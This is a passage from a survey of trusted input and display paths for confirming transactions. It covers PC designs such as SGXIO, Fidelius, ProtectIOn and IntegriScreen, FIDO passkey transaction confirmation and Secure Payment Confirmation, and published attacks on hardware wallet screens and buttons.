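Reserving the device isn't enough, because a hostile operating system can misuse the other devices. It can set up a second device to respond at the same memory addresses, forge signals from the keyboard, or order a network card to write directly into protected memory. The hypervisor has to check for the first two attacks. For the third, it uses the IOMMU, a part of the chipset that limits the memory each device can reach. The user needed a separate handheld device to learn whether the path was genuine.

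Weiser and Werner object mainly to how much work this design leaves to the hypervisor, which must load the trusted programs, schedule them, manage their memory and prove their identity to others.

In *Uni-directional Trusted Path (UTP)*, Filyanov, McCune, Sadeghi and Winandy (2011) had simplified the problem a year earlier by protecting only one direction. They explain that for some uses, such as confirming an online purchase or proving that a human is present, the system only needs to authenticate the user. Their design used Intel TXT, a processor feature that can start a small program in isolation, and a TPM, a security chip that records which software has started and signs the record. As with a phone's trusted screen, an imitation of the prompt would not produce the signed evidence. The drawback was that the whole operating system stopped while the program waited for an answer, which may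 be tolerable for one payment but not for filling in a long form.

### Adding SGX to the hypervisor

Weiser and Werner wanted to keep the operating system running and leave most of the management to SGX. In their design, the bank's program runs in an ordinary enclave. The hypervisor only has to protect the drivers (the programs that operate the keyboard and screen) and give each driver exclusive control of its device.

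The keyboard driver presents two keyboards to the operating system. In normal use, keystrokes arrive through the first. When the bank's enclave asks for a trusted path, the driver encrypts the keystrokes and sends them through the second, and only the enclave has the key. Once the path is ready, the program displays a secret that the user agreed with it earlier, so the user can recognise it as genuine.

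The hard part is verifying from inside the enclave that the hypervisor is really there. SGX treats everything outside an enclave as untrusted and does not identify what started an enclave. An attacker could run an exact copy of the driver's enclave in a fake environment, and SGX would give the copy the same keys. Weiser and Werner therefore use another enclave to check the TPM's record of how the computer started, and the hypervisor hides both the TPM and this enclave from the operating system. A copied driver cannot reach them, so it never gets approval.

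They recommend seL4, a microkernel whose 8,700 lines of C code have a formal proof of correctness. The developers first proved this for ARM processors, though the PC version shares most of the code. The paper doesn't report delays or total code size for a working system. In *PROTECTION*, Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues (2020) doubt that such a system could serve ordinary users, since verified hypervisors offer few functions, and one with many could be as large as an operating system.

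### One keystroke through Fidelius

A PC does not need a trusted hypervisor if extra hardware sits between it and its keyboard and screen. In *Fidelius*, Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues (2018) built two dongles from Raspberry Pi computers. One encrypts keystrokes, and the other adds protected content to the picture sent to the monitor. An SGX enclave on the PC communicates with both, and the browser and operating system only carry the messages.

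Suppose a customer is entering a card number in a shop's payment form and presses 7.

1. When the customer clicked on the field, the browser notified the enclave, which switched the keyboard dongle to trusted mode. Lights on the dongles came on.
2. The keyboard dongle encrypts the 7 together with a counter and the name of the website. It sends messages at a constant rate and fills the gaps with dummy values, so malware cannot learn anything from the rhythm of the typing.
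3. The operating system passes on the message, which it cannot read. The enclave decrypts it, checks that nobody has sent the same counter value before, and adds the 7 to the card number.
4. The enclave draws the updated line as an image. It also prepares a strip for the bottom of the screen, which names the website and the field. It encrypts these for the display dongle with a different key.
5. The PC sends the encrypted image to the display dongle over Bluetooth. The dongle decrypts it and lays it over the ordinary picture from the graphics card.
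6. The customer sees the 7. A screenshot taken by malware does not contain it, because the dongle adds it after the picture has left the PC.

When the customer submits the form, the enclave encrypts it for the shop's server. The enclave and the server agreed on a key earlier, after the server used attestation to check the enclave's code.

The browser decides when a field is active, so malware could switch trusted mode off in the middle of a card number. The dongles therefore wait briefly before leaving trusted mode, which gives the customer time to notice that the lights have gone out. The strip protects against malware that swaps the labels "username" and "password" so that the password ends up in a less protected field. Both defences work only if the customer checks the lights and the strip.

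### Why the mouse matters too

Dhar and colleagues argue that protecting only some of the input and output is not enough. Their first example is their own earlier device, IntegriKey, which signs keystrokes but does not control the screen. Suppose the customer types 500 for Anna's payment and malware displays only 50. The customer assumes that one key did not register and types another zero. The device has now recorded 5,000 from genuine keystrokes. Gobioff and colleagues had shown that a trusted keyboard needs at least one bit of trusted output, and IntegriKey provided none.

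Fidelius protects the text in the fields but leaves the operating system in control of the mouse. Malware can therefore click "submit" before the user has finished. Dhar and colleagues give the example of an industrial controller's web page, where a click while the user is still editing the units could misconfigure the machine. Malware can also show a false pointer, so that users believe they are typing in a harmless field. To detect these attacks, users would have to keep watching two lights and the strip, even when doing nothing sensitive.

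ProtectIOn, an alternative that does not use an enclave, puts the keyboard, mouse and monitor behind a single device called the IOHub. For a bank payment, for example, the bank's server signs a description of the payment form, and a script in the browser turns it into a QR code on the page. The IOHub finds the code in the video signal, checks the signature and draws the form over the code. When the pointer enters the form, the IOHub dims the rest of the screen and stops forwarding mouse and keyboard input to the PC. After the customer clicks "OK", the IOHub signs the entries and passes them to the browser by imitating a keyboard. The server rejects protected entries without the IOHub's signature.

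Malware can copy the dimmed screen, but it can't use the entries it collects there to make a payment. It could still steal a password that way, so the user has to remember to press a secure attention key before entering anything secret.

| | Fidelius | ProtectIOn |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | 8,450 lines in the enclave, without the dongles' code | About 6,300 lines on the IOHub, plus about 122,000 for its small Linux system |
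| Delay for input | 10.59 ms | 0.17 ms for a keystroke, 0.25 ms for the mouse |
| Delay for display | 201.8 ms from key press to display, without transfer times | 21.76 ms per picture |
| Picture | 1280 × 720 pixels | At most 25 pictures per second at 1080p |
| Added hardware | Two Raspberry Pis and a video adapter | A Raspberry Pi, two Arduino boards and a video adapter, about $140 in total |

The delays are not directly comparable, since Fidelius's figure includes the enclave's work and ProtectIOn's mainly measures what the IOHub adds. Still, waiting a fifth of a second for a character to appear is a nuisance. Eskandarian and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to the display dongle's software, which treats the video signal as a camera picture and which better hardware could replace. In the table, ProtectIOn also has a less obvious drawback, because its Linux system is about twenty times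 the size of its protection code. Neither device has as little trusted code as the "low TCB" label suggests, though both have far less than the millions of lines in a browser.

### A phone that watches the screen

*IntegriScreen* requires no changes to the PC or its cables. The user places a phone with its camera facing the PC's screen, then fills in the form as usual. The phone reads the entries by text recognition and sends them to the server over its own connection. The server accepts the form only if the phone's entries match those from the PC.

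That comparison would miss malware that changes the account number on the screen just before the user submits the form, since both versions would then contain the thief's number. So the phone watches continuously and applies rules. The form must have a visible border, and the active field must be highlighted. While the user types an amount, nothing outside that field may change. The phone also compares the labels and their positions with a description from the server, so malware cannot replace "USD" with another currency.

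In tests on three mobile devices, the system detected over 98% of the attacks. In a study, 15 participants were highly likely to notice the remaining attacks after little instruction, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The design requires an uncompromised phone held still at a suitable angle, and it does not keep the entries secret from the PC.

Dhar and colleagues, three of whom also worked on IntegriScreen, had rejected a simpler idea in which a device takes a screenshot at the moment of the click. The screenshot would miss whatever malware had shown earlier, and attackers can craft images that fool recognition software. Watching the screen continuously deals with the first problem, but the second is a risk for any system that uses a camera to read text.

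### Which device, and on whose desk?

Any design that uses keys must specify who holds them. The Fidelius researchers skipped this step in their prototype and loaded the keys by hand. For a real product, they suggest either pairing the dongles with a new PC before it goes online or having each side attest to the other. If only the enclave attests, malware can pose as a keyboard. ProtectIOn leaves the problem to whoever issues the IOHub. A bank could install its own certificate in the device, while a vendor serving many websites would have to maintain a list of approved ones.

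Enclaves are also open to the relay attacks that threaten phones, because attestation does not show whose machine the processor is in. Dhar and colleagues warn that malware could redirect everything a Fidelius user types to an enclave on the attacker's machine. SGXIO faced the same danger with the TPM. A compromised hypervisor would leave a bad record in the local chip, but an attacker could fetch a clean one from a chip elsewhere. Weiser and Werner propose that the company that assembles the PC register its TPM with the checking enclave in advance. This works, but users then have to trust that company too.

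Graphics hardware is another obstacle because a hypervisor that protects the screen needs a complicated trusted driver for it. Drivers for shared connections such as USB are complicated too. Fidelius and ProtectIOn avoid the graphics card by changing the signal after it leaves the PC. This suits a desktop computer, but a laptop's built-in screen has no external cable for a dongle.

### Why PCs still lack such a path

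None of these designs became a common product. The papers describe only prototypes, so they don't document why, but several reasons are plausible. Users would gain nothing until websites marked their forms and changed their servers, and websites would have no reason to do that until users had the hardware. Banks already had card readers and phone apps, which require no change to the PC. Eskandarian and colleagues suspect that a similar problem affected Microsoft's earlier Palladium project, later renamed NGSCB, which would have isolated programs in hardware. Microsoft scaled it back in 2005, presumably because applications were difficult to adapt to it.

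Relying on SGX was also a problem. Intel decided which enclaves could run with full protection, and Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledged that attacks had already made the existing version of SGX too weak for Fidelius. Intel later removed SGX from its ordinary PC processors, starting with the 11th-generation Core chips, and kept it for servers.

Recent work on protected input and output has focused on servers, specifically on confidential virtual machines, which isolate a whole virtual computer from the company that owns the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists "trusted I/O" among the additions in current processors. Operators have to enable this feature separately. It lets devices exchange data with protected memory after the virtual machine has checked their identity. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes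 a network that combines Intel's version with Nvidia graphics processors to keep AI models secret from the machines' owners.

In that network the graphics processor performs calculations, and no user reads payment details from it. The same techniques might one day let a PC's graphics card draw a window that the operating system cannot change, but the monitor and keyboard would still need a protected connection, and the user would still need a way to recognise the window. In October 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues gave examples of input that malware cannot operate. They named the buttons and touchscreens on hardware wallets and the side buttons and biometric sensors on phones, but not the keyboard of a PC.

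## What can a security key or passkey confirm about a transaction?

PCs have no trusted screen, but many PC users own a device with a button or sensor that malware cannot operate. Security keys and passkeys follow the FIDO2 standards from the FIDO Alliance (an industry body for login technology) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A passkey is a private key that replaces a password and works for only one website. An authenticator, which can be a security key, a phone or part of a laptop, stores the passkey and signs with it.

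### What the authenticator signs

Websites reach the authenticator through a browser interface that W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) defines. Its current version, Level 3, became a finished standard on 25 August 2026. When a customer logs in to a bank:

1. The bank's server sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, with the challenge, the type of request and the address of the site.
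3. The browser gives the authenticator the bank's identifier (usually its domain name) and a hash of the client data.
4. The customer touches the authenticator, and may also have to use a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The authenticator signs.

If r is the bank's identifier, f a set of flags, k a counter and d the client data, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, H(r) ‖ f ‖ k ‖ H(d))

In the signed response from a security key or passkey, one flag records that somebody was present, and another records that the authenticator checked who it was. The response also protects against phishing because it is tied to the site's address. As *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) explains, the browser reports this address rather than the site, so a login on a fake site cannot produce a valid signature for the real one.

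None of these fields describes a payment.

### Putting the payment into the challenge

A bank can get around this by calculating the challenge from the payment instead of choosing it at random:

c = H(n ‖ a ‖ p)

Here a is the amount, p the payee's account number and n a number that never repeats. Thales, a security technology supplier, sells a version of this that works with any FIDO authenticator, because the authenticator signs this challenge like any other. As with dynamic linking codes, changing the amount afterwards invalidates the signature.

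The customer still depends on the web page or app to show the payment, and Thales leaves that task to the application. Suppose a customer wants to send Anna 500 euros, and a malicious script has got into the bank's page:

1. The customer enters the payment. The script sends the bank an order for 5,000 euros to a thief.
2. The bank hashes the thief's order into a challenge and returns it.
3. The page displays "500 euros to Anna".
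4. The browser opens its usual passkey prompt, which does not mention a payment.
5. The customer touches the fingerprint sensor, and the authenticator signs.
6. The bank finds that the signature, the site's address, the flags and the challenge are all correct. It pays the thief.

The prompt can even suggest that the customer is doing something else. In the 2020 bug report *Current WebAuthn popup dialog text restricts use to sign-in use cases*, at.brand complained that Safari's prompt confused people approving a payment because it referred to signing in.

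A screen on the security key would not help by itself, because the key receives only the hash of the client data. In *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, a discussion among developers of the standard, a token maker describes discovering this after expecting to send its token a challenge containing the transaction. The token could not display the amount and account number because they cannot be recovered from a hash.

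### Transaction confirmation in FIDO UAF

The FIDO Alliance had already specified a way to show the payment to the user. Its Universal Authentication Framework (UAF), an older protocol for phone apps, has a mode called transaction confirmation. *How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (2021) describes how it works:

1. The bank's server sends a challenge with the text or image that the user should see.
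2. Software on the phone passes both to a module that operates the authenticator.
3. The module or the authenticator displays the content, and the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The authenticator signs a response that includes a hash of the content. A separate value indicates whether the user saw the content and confirmed it.
5. The bank compares the hash with its own copy of the content.

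According to the specification, as quoted in Shin (2017), transaction confirmation means the bank has to trust only the component that displays the content. With an ordinary login, it has to trust the whole app, which can do anything once the user has logged in.

UAF does not specify how well protected that component must be. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) allows ordinary privileged software, a hardened app, a TEE with GlobalPlatform's trusted screen, or a separate device with its own display. In October 2020, the FIDO Alliance (2020) published a format for keys that use Android Protected Confirmation. If the attestation names the authenticator's model, the bank can look up in a FIDO database how that model displays transactions. A valid confirmation can come from a tamper-resistant device or from an app that malware could rewrite, and a bank can tell which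 only if it checks.

Products clearly supported the feature, but it is unclear how many people ever used it. According to the white paper, phone and smartwatch apps already supported it, and OneSpan's *Integration of FIDO-Based Transaction Data Signing* explains what a UAF authenticator with a built-in display does. But John Bradley of the security-key maker Yubico, writing as ve7jtb in 2025, said that UAF's version had been documented but never implemented for users. One of the white paper's two editors, Rolf Lindemann, worked for Nok Nok Labs, which sells FIDO software. Neither the white paper nor Bradley gives usage figures.

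### Two extensions that browsers never adopted

The first level of Web Authentication, which W3C completed in March 2019, brought transaction confirmation to websites through two optional extensions, txAuthSimple for plain text and txAuthGeneric for other formats. Lindemann (2020) explains that with txAuthSimple a site could supply any sentence, such as an order to transfer $1,000 between two accounts, and the authenticator had to display it. The authenticator signed only if the user agreed and gave the right gesture, and the signature covered the sentence.

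If browsers had supported this, a security key with a screen would have shown 5,000 euros and the thief's account, and the customer could have refused. But an extension works only if both the browser and the authenticator support it. In March 2020, Jones (2020) proposed deleting every Level 1 extension that no released browser had implemented, and Bradley (2020), in *remove unimplemented extensions*, made the change a month later. Lundberg (2021) reports that representatives of the major browsers had no plans to support these extensions. The old definitions remain valid, as Waite (2021) points out, but they do not work in practice.

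Browser support was missing. Rusnak (2021) called the removal a great shame because FIDO2 tokens with displays already existed. Bradley later said the browsers' reason was that a login prompt containing free text would need a lot of design work to make users understand that they were both logging in and signing something.

In *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (2024), Lindemann proposed letting the browser show the transaction text if the authenticator had no screen. Text shown only by the browser would appear in the client data, while text shown by the authenticator would also appear in a part that the authenticator wrote (timcappalli, 2025, *Closed Pull Request*). A bank could then have told whether the browser or the authenticator had displayed the payment. Cappalli (2025) closed the proposal in April 2025 because nobody in the working group was sponsoring it.

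### Secure Payment Confirmation

Browser makers were more willing to display payments, which have a few fixed fields and leave less room for confusion than free text. *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024) reports that Google and the payment company Stripe started Secure Payment Confirmation, which uses passkeys but has the browser draw the payment dialog. Under W3C's specification, *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), the page gives the browser the total, the payee and the account or card to charge. The browser displays these in its own dialog and writes them into the client data, which the authenticator's signature covers. The challenge is again just a random number. A script in the page cannot alter the dialog or the client data.

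The payee field can hold a name, a web address or both. There is no separate field for an account number, so a bank that wants customers to check Anna's would have to include it with her name. If the malicious script again orders 5,000 euros for the thief, it has to choose what to tell the browser:

- If it passes on the thief's payment, the dialog shows 5,000 euros and the thief's account. A customer who reads it will cancel.
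- If it passes on 500 euros and Anna's details, the customer approves. The signed data then contain 500 euros and Anna, which do not match the order, so the bank refuses to pay.

The bank itself has to compare the signed details with the transaction it was asked to carry out, as it does with Android Protected Confirmation. This is especially important in online shops, because Secure Payment Confirmation lets a shop use the bank's passkey to request approval. W3C gives the example of a merchant who reports a $100 purchase to the bank but passes $1 to the browser. The bank's login system must also check the type of request in the client data and reject payment approvals. Otherwise a dishonest shop could use a customer's payment approval to log in to the bank. British card readers also risked confusing the two.

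Malware that controls the browser or the operating system defeats the method. It can show a payment of 500 euros to Anna while writing the thief's payment into the client data. The authenticator receives only a hash of that data and signs it when the customer touches the sensor. The specification's security guarantees cover malicious websites and scripts, but not this kind of malware.

The bank cannot rule out that malware has tampered with the browser, because an authenticator can attest to itself but not to the browser. Many passkeys also sync across a person's devices, so some regulators may not accept them as proof that the customer has a particular device. A newer feature, the browser-bound key, lets the browser add a second signature with a key that never leaves the device. This signature is evidence that the same browser took part as before, but not that it displayed the payment correctly.

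The specification also has an automated testing mode, in which the browser skips the dialog and proceeds as if the user had read and accepted it. The browser is supposed to check first that it is running under test software. No field in the signed data marks such an approval, so a bank could not tell it from one where the customer saw the dialog. A real authenticator would still require the customer's fingerprint or PIN.

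Secure Payment Confirmation is not yet a finished standard. W3C's version of 2 July 2026 is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, and the group must show two independent implementations before the draft can advance. Delitz, whose article was last updated in May 2026, lists only Chrome and Edge as supporting it, and both use the same browser engine. Shops still need another method for customers with Safari or Firefox. W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) records that Chrome was about to add a function for checking which features are available, such as browser-bound keys in hardware. Lindemann also notes that the dialog covers only payments, so it cannot, for example, show a patient which health data a hospital will receive.

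| Method | Who draws the prompt | What a valid signature tells the bank | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with the payment in the challenge | The web page or app | The customer used the passkey for this order, but may have seen a different one | Any passkey |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | The customer saw this payment if the browser and operating system were intact | Chrome and Edge |
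| UAF with a software display | The operating system or the authenticator's software | The customer saw this text if the phone's software was intact | Some phone apps |
| UAF with a hardware display | The authenticator or a TEE | The customer saw this text if the attested hardware worked correctly | Few devices |
| txAuthSimple | The authenticator | The customer saw this text if the authenticator worked correctly | No current browser |

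### Wallet apps and keys with displays

When Cappalli closed the extension proposal, he referred its supporters to work on digital credentials. These are signed records, such as a driving licence or a bank's confirmation of an account, kept in a phone's wallet app. Websites can request them through a protocol called OpenID4VP. Since summer 2024, according to minutes from March 2025 (W3C, 2025), the request has been able to include a transaction, which the wallet displays and the user signs with a key tied to one of the credentials. The bank then checks the credential and compares the signed hash with the transaction, according to the developer guide *Validate transaction data*.

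The European Union plans to use this for payments. TS12, the payment specification for its digital identity wallet, defines data types for payments, payment mandates, logins and account access. *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets* (2026) gives 24 December 2027 as the date from which banks must accept the wallet if a customer asks to use it. In May, however, Rundgren (2026) wrote in *EBA taking over EUDIW-4-Payments standardization* that none of the governments' versions appeared to support payments, though this is one participant's impression. W3C's *Digital Credentials* (2026), which specifies the browser interface for requesting credentials, was still a draft on 30 November.

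Unlike Secure Payment Confirmation, the wallet can show any kind of transaction. But it is a phone app, so it has the same weakness as the German banks' approval apps if the customer also orders the payment on that phone.

Other companies put the screen on the authenticator. Talisman, a token from the security company Wultra, has a two-line display and asks for a PIN, according to The Paypers. The token receives only a hash of the client data, so Wultra puts the payment details in the credential ID, an unhashed label that tells the authenticator which passkey to use. Dvořák (2025) says this is stable and proposes standardizing it, but only for separate devices. Bradley advises caution. The method does not work with passkeys that the authenticator finds without a credential ID, and long credential IDs trigger faults in Apple's systems. It probably also breaks FIDO's certification rules, and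 Chrome and other browsers have blocked similar attempts.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) avoids special hardware by running FIDO2 once on each of two devices with screens, such as a laptop and a phone. The customer approves the same payment on both, so malware on just one device cannot hide a changed payment from a customer who reads both screens. The drawback is the effort. According to the FIDO Alliance's white paper, approving on a second device already requires customers to fetch their phone, unlock it, open the notification, read the payment again and approve it.

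## Is a hardware wallet's screen a display that can be trusted?

A security key with a screen could not show its owner a payment, because the browser sent it only a hash. Hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, receive the whole transaction and can display it before they sign. Suppose the owner wants to send Anna 0.01 bitcoin:

1. The owner enters the amount and Anna's address, a string of characters derived from her public key, in a program on the host.
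2. The program prepares the transaction and sends it to the wallet.
3. The wallet displays the amount and the address.
4. The owner checks them and presses a button on the wallet.
5. The wallet signs with its private key and returns the signed transaction, which the host sends to the Bitcoin network.

Security researcher Saleem Rashid (2018) considers a hardware wallet usable only if it has its own screen and buttons, because protecting the key does not stop malware from changing a transaction's recipient. In 2014, the manufacturer Ledger sold a wallet with neither, which Rashid calls dangerous to use.

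If m is the transaction, D(m) the text that the wallet displays and sk the private key, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, m)

For the owner to see what they sign, the wallet must generate the text on its screen from the same message it signs, and that text must include everything important.

The wallet cannot verify that an address belongs to Anna, the intended recipient, so its owner has to compare the address with a source that the host does not control. For example, Anna could read the address over the phone from her own wallet's screen. Ledger's security target for the Stax, a document for a French government certification, makes the user responsible for checking the address and the transaction details.

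The Bitcoin network accepts any valid signature, whether it comes from a wallet or from a thief's PC with a copy of the key, and no bank checks the payment afterwards. Attestation can therefore only help the owner and the manufacturer find out whether the wallet is genuine, ideally before the owner uses it to store money.

### Which chip controls the screen?

The Trezor One uses a single general-purpose microcontroller. Dmitry Nedospasov, Thomas Roth and Josh Datko explained in *Wallet.fail*, a talk at the German hacker conference 35C3 in December 2018, that this chip runs the display, the two buttons and the USB connection. It also stores the seed, a secret from which the wallet derives all its private keys. Because the same chip displays and signs the payment, an attacker has to change its firmware to make it sign a different payment from the one on the screen. But ordinary microcontrollers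 offer little protection against a thief with laboratory equipment.

Ledger's Nano S, announced in 2016, keeps its keys in a secure element. The secure element cannot operate a display or a USB port, so a microcontroller does both and also reports button presses. The secure element signs transactions but cannot check what the owner saw. Roth pointed out that someone who controlled the microcontroller could display one transaction and have the secure element sign another. Enclaves on PCs have the same problem, since they cannot check what the operating system shows the user.

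Ledger later moved control of the screen to the secure element, which also receives the touches or button presses, according to its security targets for the Stax and Nano X. The microcontroller handles USB and Bluetooth. Trezor's newer Safe 3 and Safe 5 also have a secure element, but it only protects secrets, and the microcontroller still does the signing.

| Wallet | What protects the keys | What signs | What controls the screen and buttons |
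|---|---|---|---|
| Trezor One | Microcontroller | Microcontroller | Microcontroller |
| Ledger Nano S | Secure element | Secure element | Microcontroller |
| Ledger Nano X and Stax | Secure element | Secure element | Secure element |
| Trezor Safe 3 and Safe 5 | Secure element, which requires the PIN | Microcontroller | Microcontroller |

Ledger's own documents are inconsistent. Its developer guide, *Hardware architecture*, still describes the microcontroller as a router between the secure element and the screen and buttons in all current models. The security targets are more specific, so they are better evidence for the Nano X and Stax. They do not cover the Nano S Plus, which according to the guide uses the same type of microcontroller as the Nano S.

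### How to check that a wallet is genuine

Each Ledger wallet creates a key pair in the factory, and Ledger signs the public key. When the owner installs an app or updates the wallet, Ledger's server uses this signed key to check that the secure element is genuine. Owners can also run the check with a command-line program. Rashid reports that Ledger considered this check strong enough to make tamper-evident packaging unnecessary, and that its technology chief told customers they could safely buy wallets on eBay.

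The certificate identifies only the secure element. At each start, the secure element in the Nano S also checked the microcontroller by requesting its entire memory contents and verifying a signature over them. This check is weak because the microcontroller itself supplies the contents being verified. Ledger relied on the microcontroller's memory being too small to hold both the genuine firmware and an attacker's additions.

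Trezor's desktop program makes two checks on the Safe 3, according to Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025). In the first, the secure element signs a random challenge, but only if the microcontroller proves that it knows a secret the factory gave to both chips. In the second, the microcontroller hashes a random challenge together with its own firmware, and the program compares the result with known versions. This shows only that the microcontroller has access to the genuine firmware, not that it is running it.

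### Attacks that took over the display

Rashid found in November 2017 that the Nano S's memory contained two copies of some routines. He replaced one copy with about 250 bytes of his own code, which sent the secure element the memory contents it expected and controlled the screen. The device still passed Ledger's check that it was genuine.

Rashid demonstrated the attack on the recovery phrase, the 24 words that the wallet displays during setup so that the owner can back up the seed. His modified wallet produced a phrase he already knew, and his code suppressed the warning that the setup program was not genuine. Anyone who knows the phrase can derive every key in the wallet. Rashid made his phrase deliberately obvious by repeating the word "abandon" 23 times, but a criminal could make the phrase look random.

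Ledger initially dismissed the finding as implausible, as Krebs on Security (2018) also reported. Rashid sent working code three days after his first report, and Ledger released an update the following March. In *Firmware 1.4* (2018), Ledger called a dishonest reseller the most likely attacker and said that a successful update proved that nobody had tampered with the wallet. Rashid thought this too narrow, because malware on a PC could display a fake error message to persuade the owner to install altered firmware. *Ledger Security Bulletin 002* (2018), by the company's security research team, Ledger Donjon, says that altered firmware could in theory simulate button presses, but that Rashid had not demonstrated this.

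The update removed the duplicate routines, filled the spare memory and measured how quickly the microcontroller answered. Ledger said this fully solved the problem. Rashid, who had not been able to test the update, doubted that a secure element running at up to 28 MHz could reliably time a microcontroller running at up to 80 MHz.

At the December 2018 conference, Roth showed that his team could load its own firmware through a different flaw, in the update process, and play the game Snake on the wallet. The team also said it had working code that would pass the improved check. Ledger's *Still Got Your Crypto* (2018) replied that Snake ran in a mode in which the secure element does not start, and that the team had not demonstrated the bypass. That is a fair description of what the audience saw. Ledger fixed the update flaw, but it remained difficult to have a chip prove what is in its own memory.

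In 2020, researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken reported that the Nano X's microcontroller no longer drew the screen but could still switch it off. A fake website could get the owner to approve a transaction by telling them which buttons to press while the screen was dark. The researchers also reported an attack that made the wallet act as a keyboard. The attack required physical access before the owner installed the first app. Ledger Donjon's *Ledger Security Bulletin 013* (2020) describes the fix, in which the secure element checks the microcontroller's firmware at each start, as on the Nano S. Google's rules for Android phones protect the confirmation button's wire, and the Nano X shows that the wires to the display need the same protection.

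### A button that someone else presses

Datko attacked the input instead, by putting a small radio receiver in a Nano S to press the "yes" button when he sent a signal. The parts cost $3.16, and the receiver worked from 11 metres away, the length of his basement. The wallet still passed Ledger's check, which covers the chips but not extra parts connected to the button.

With this implant, an attacker can steal funds even when the display is completely accurate. Malware on the host requests a payment to the attacker, the wallet shows the attacker's address, and the owner sees the address disappear as the attacker approves the payment.

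Ledger called this attack impractical because the attacker needs access to the wallet, malware on the PC and a place to wait nearby until the owner has entered the PIN. The company argued that a hidden camera would be easier. It announced no firmware change and pointed out that owners can open the case and look for added parts. Rashid had complained earlier that Ledger's comparison photos did not show the back of the circuit board.

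### Secrets that leak from the screen

As Gobioff and colleagues argued, approving a payment does not require a private channel. But a wallet also uses its screen for the PIN and the recovery phrase, and anyone who reads the phrase can take all the money without having the wallet.

The same conference team picked up radio signals from the connection to the display of the Ledger Blue, a larger model. A machine-learning program they trained on the signals recognised PIN digits with about 90% accuracy. Ledger replied that the method works only if the wallet, cable and receiver stay in exactly the same position. It promised to arrange the digits randomly, as it already did on the Nano S.

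In 2019 Christian Reitter reported a leak through the power supply of small OLED screens, which use more power when more pixels are lit. The screen updates row by row, so a measuring device in the USB cable could estimate how many pixels were lit in each row and infer part of the text. Ledger's *OLED screen (minor) vulnerability* (2019) describes reproducing the effect and distinguishing words of a recovery phrase. In response, the company varied the contrast and other settings at random and displayed secrets in inverted colours. Ledger found no sign that anyone had used the attack, but said that such leaks "can never be fully solved". It advised especially cautious owners to set up the wallet on a wall charger or battery.

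Other manufacturers used the same type of screen. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-14353 Detail* lists the flaw for Trezor One firmware before version 1.8.2. Coinkite, which makes the Coldcard wallet, dismissed the attack as completely impractical in *Mitigations in v2.1.2* but added protection anyway.

### Counterfeit and altered wallets

All the protections fail if a criminal made or altered the wallet before the owner received it. Slides by the hardware security firm Grand Idea Studio describe fake Trezors, sold on a Russian marketplace, whose recovery phrases came from a set prepared in advance. The owner could check every address and still lose the funds, because the sellers already had the keys.

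Criminals also mailed altered Nano X wallets to Ledger customers whose details had leaked in a 2020 data breach. The wallets contained a hidden USB stick. According to Kraken, a program on the stick prompted owners to enter their recovery phrase when they plugged the wallet into a computer. The attack did not involve the wallet's screen, which protects the recovery phrase only if the owner knows never to type the phrase into a PC.

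Seals on the box do little to reveal tampering. Datko removed Trezor's seals with a hairdryer and left no residue. He also read about 250 one-star Amazon reviews of Ledger wallets, many of them from customers unsure whether the box should have had a sticker. Trail of Bits' *10 Rules for the Secure Use of Cryptocurrency Hardware Wallets* (2018) recommends buying directly from the manufacturer. Ledger's security target for the Stax assumes that the owner bought from an official seller and checked for tampering. It excludes attacks in which a thief takes a wallet, alters it and returns it.

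### Findings from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Ledger's research team showed that an altered Trezor Safe 3 could pass both of Trezor's checks. They removed the microcontroller from the board and disturbed its power supply to read the secret it shared with the secure element. They could then install their own firmware and still answer the checks correctly. Such firmware could choose the seed from about four billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all and empty the accounts remotely.

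Ledger competes with Trezor, but Trezor (2024) confirmed the result and said the Safe 5 was not affected because it has a newer microcontroller. According to ForkLog, Trezor told customers who bought from official sources that they were safe, and acknowledged that new firmware could not fix the problem. The secure element still improved the wallet. Ledger's researchers say it stops the inexpensive attacks that let a thief extract the seed from earlier models, as the conference team did with a Trezor One.

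Trezor's Safe 7 uses a different secure element, the TROPIC01, whose design is public. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, published in June 2026, describes using a laser to disturb the chip while it checked the signature on its firmware. The chip's manufacturer, Tropic Square, then found a way to run its own firmware on the chip and extract a secret used to protect the PIN. Trezor replied that the chip is one of three independent layers, that it does not store the keys to customers' funds, and that an attacker could not use the flaw to permanently install malicious firmware in a wallet. In August 2026 Trezor added another Safe 7 flaw to its list of fixed flaws, authenticity proofs that were not bound to their secure element.

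Ledger's recent models have had a less harmful flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15645* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a missing check in the microcontroller's update process on the Nano X, Flex and Stax. An attacker could use the flaw to disable the wallet permanently, but owners who still have their recovery phrase can restore their keys on another wallet.

### When the screen is genuine but not enough

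A wallet with intact firmware can still mislead its owner if two different transactions produce the same text D(m). Trezor's security page lists such a case from August 2026, in which the wallet could sign a payment ID in the cryptocurrency Monero without displaying it. Recipients such as exchanges have used these IDs to tell which customer a payment belongs to. The owner could check the amount and the address and miss a changed ID, much as chipTAN users could not see the account numbers in a batch.

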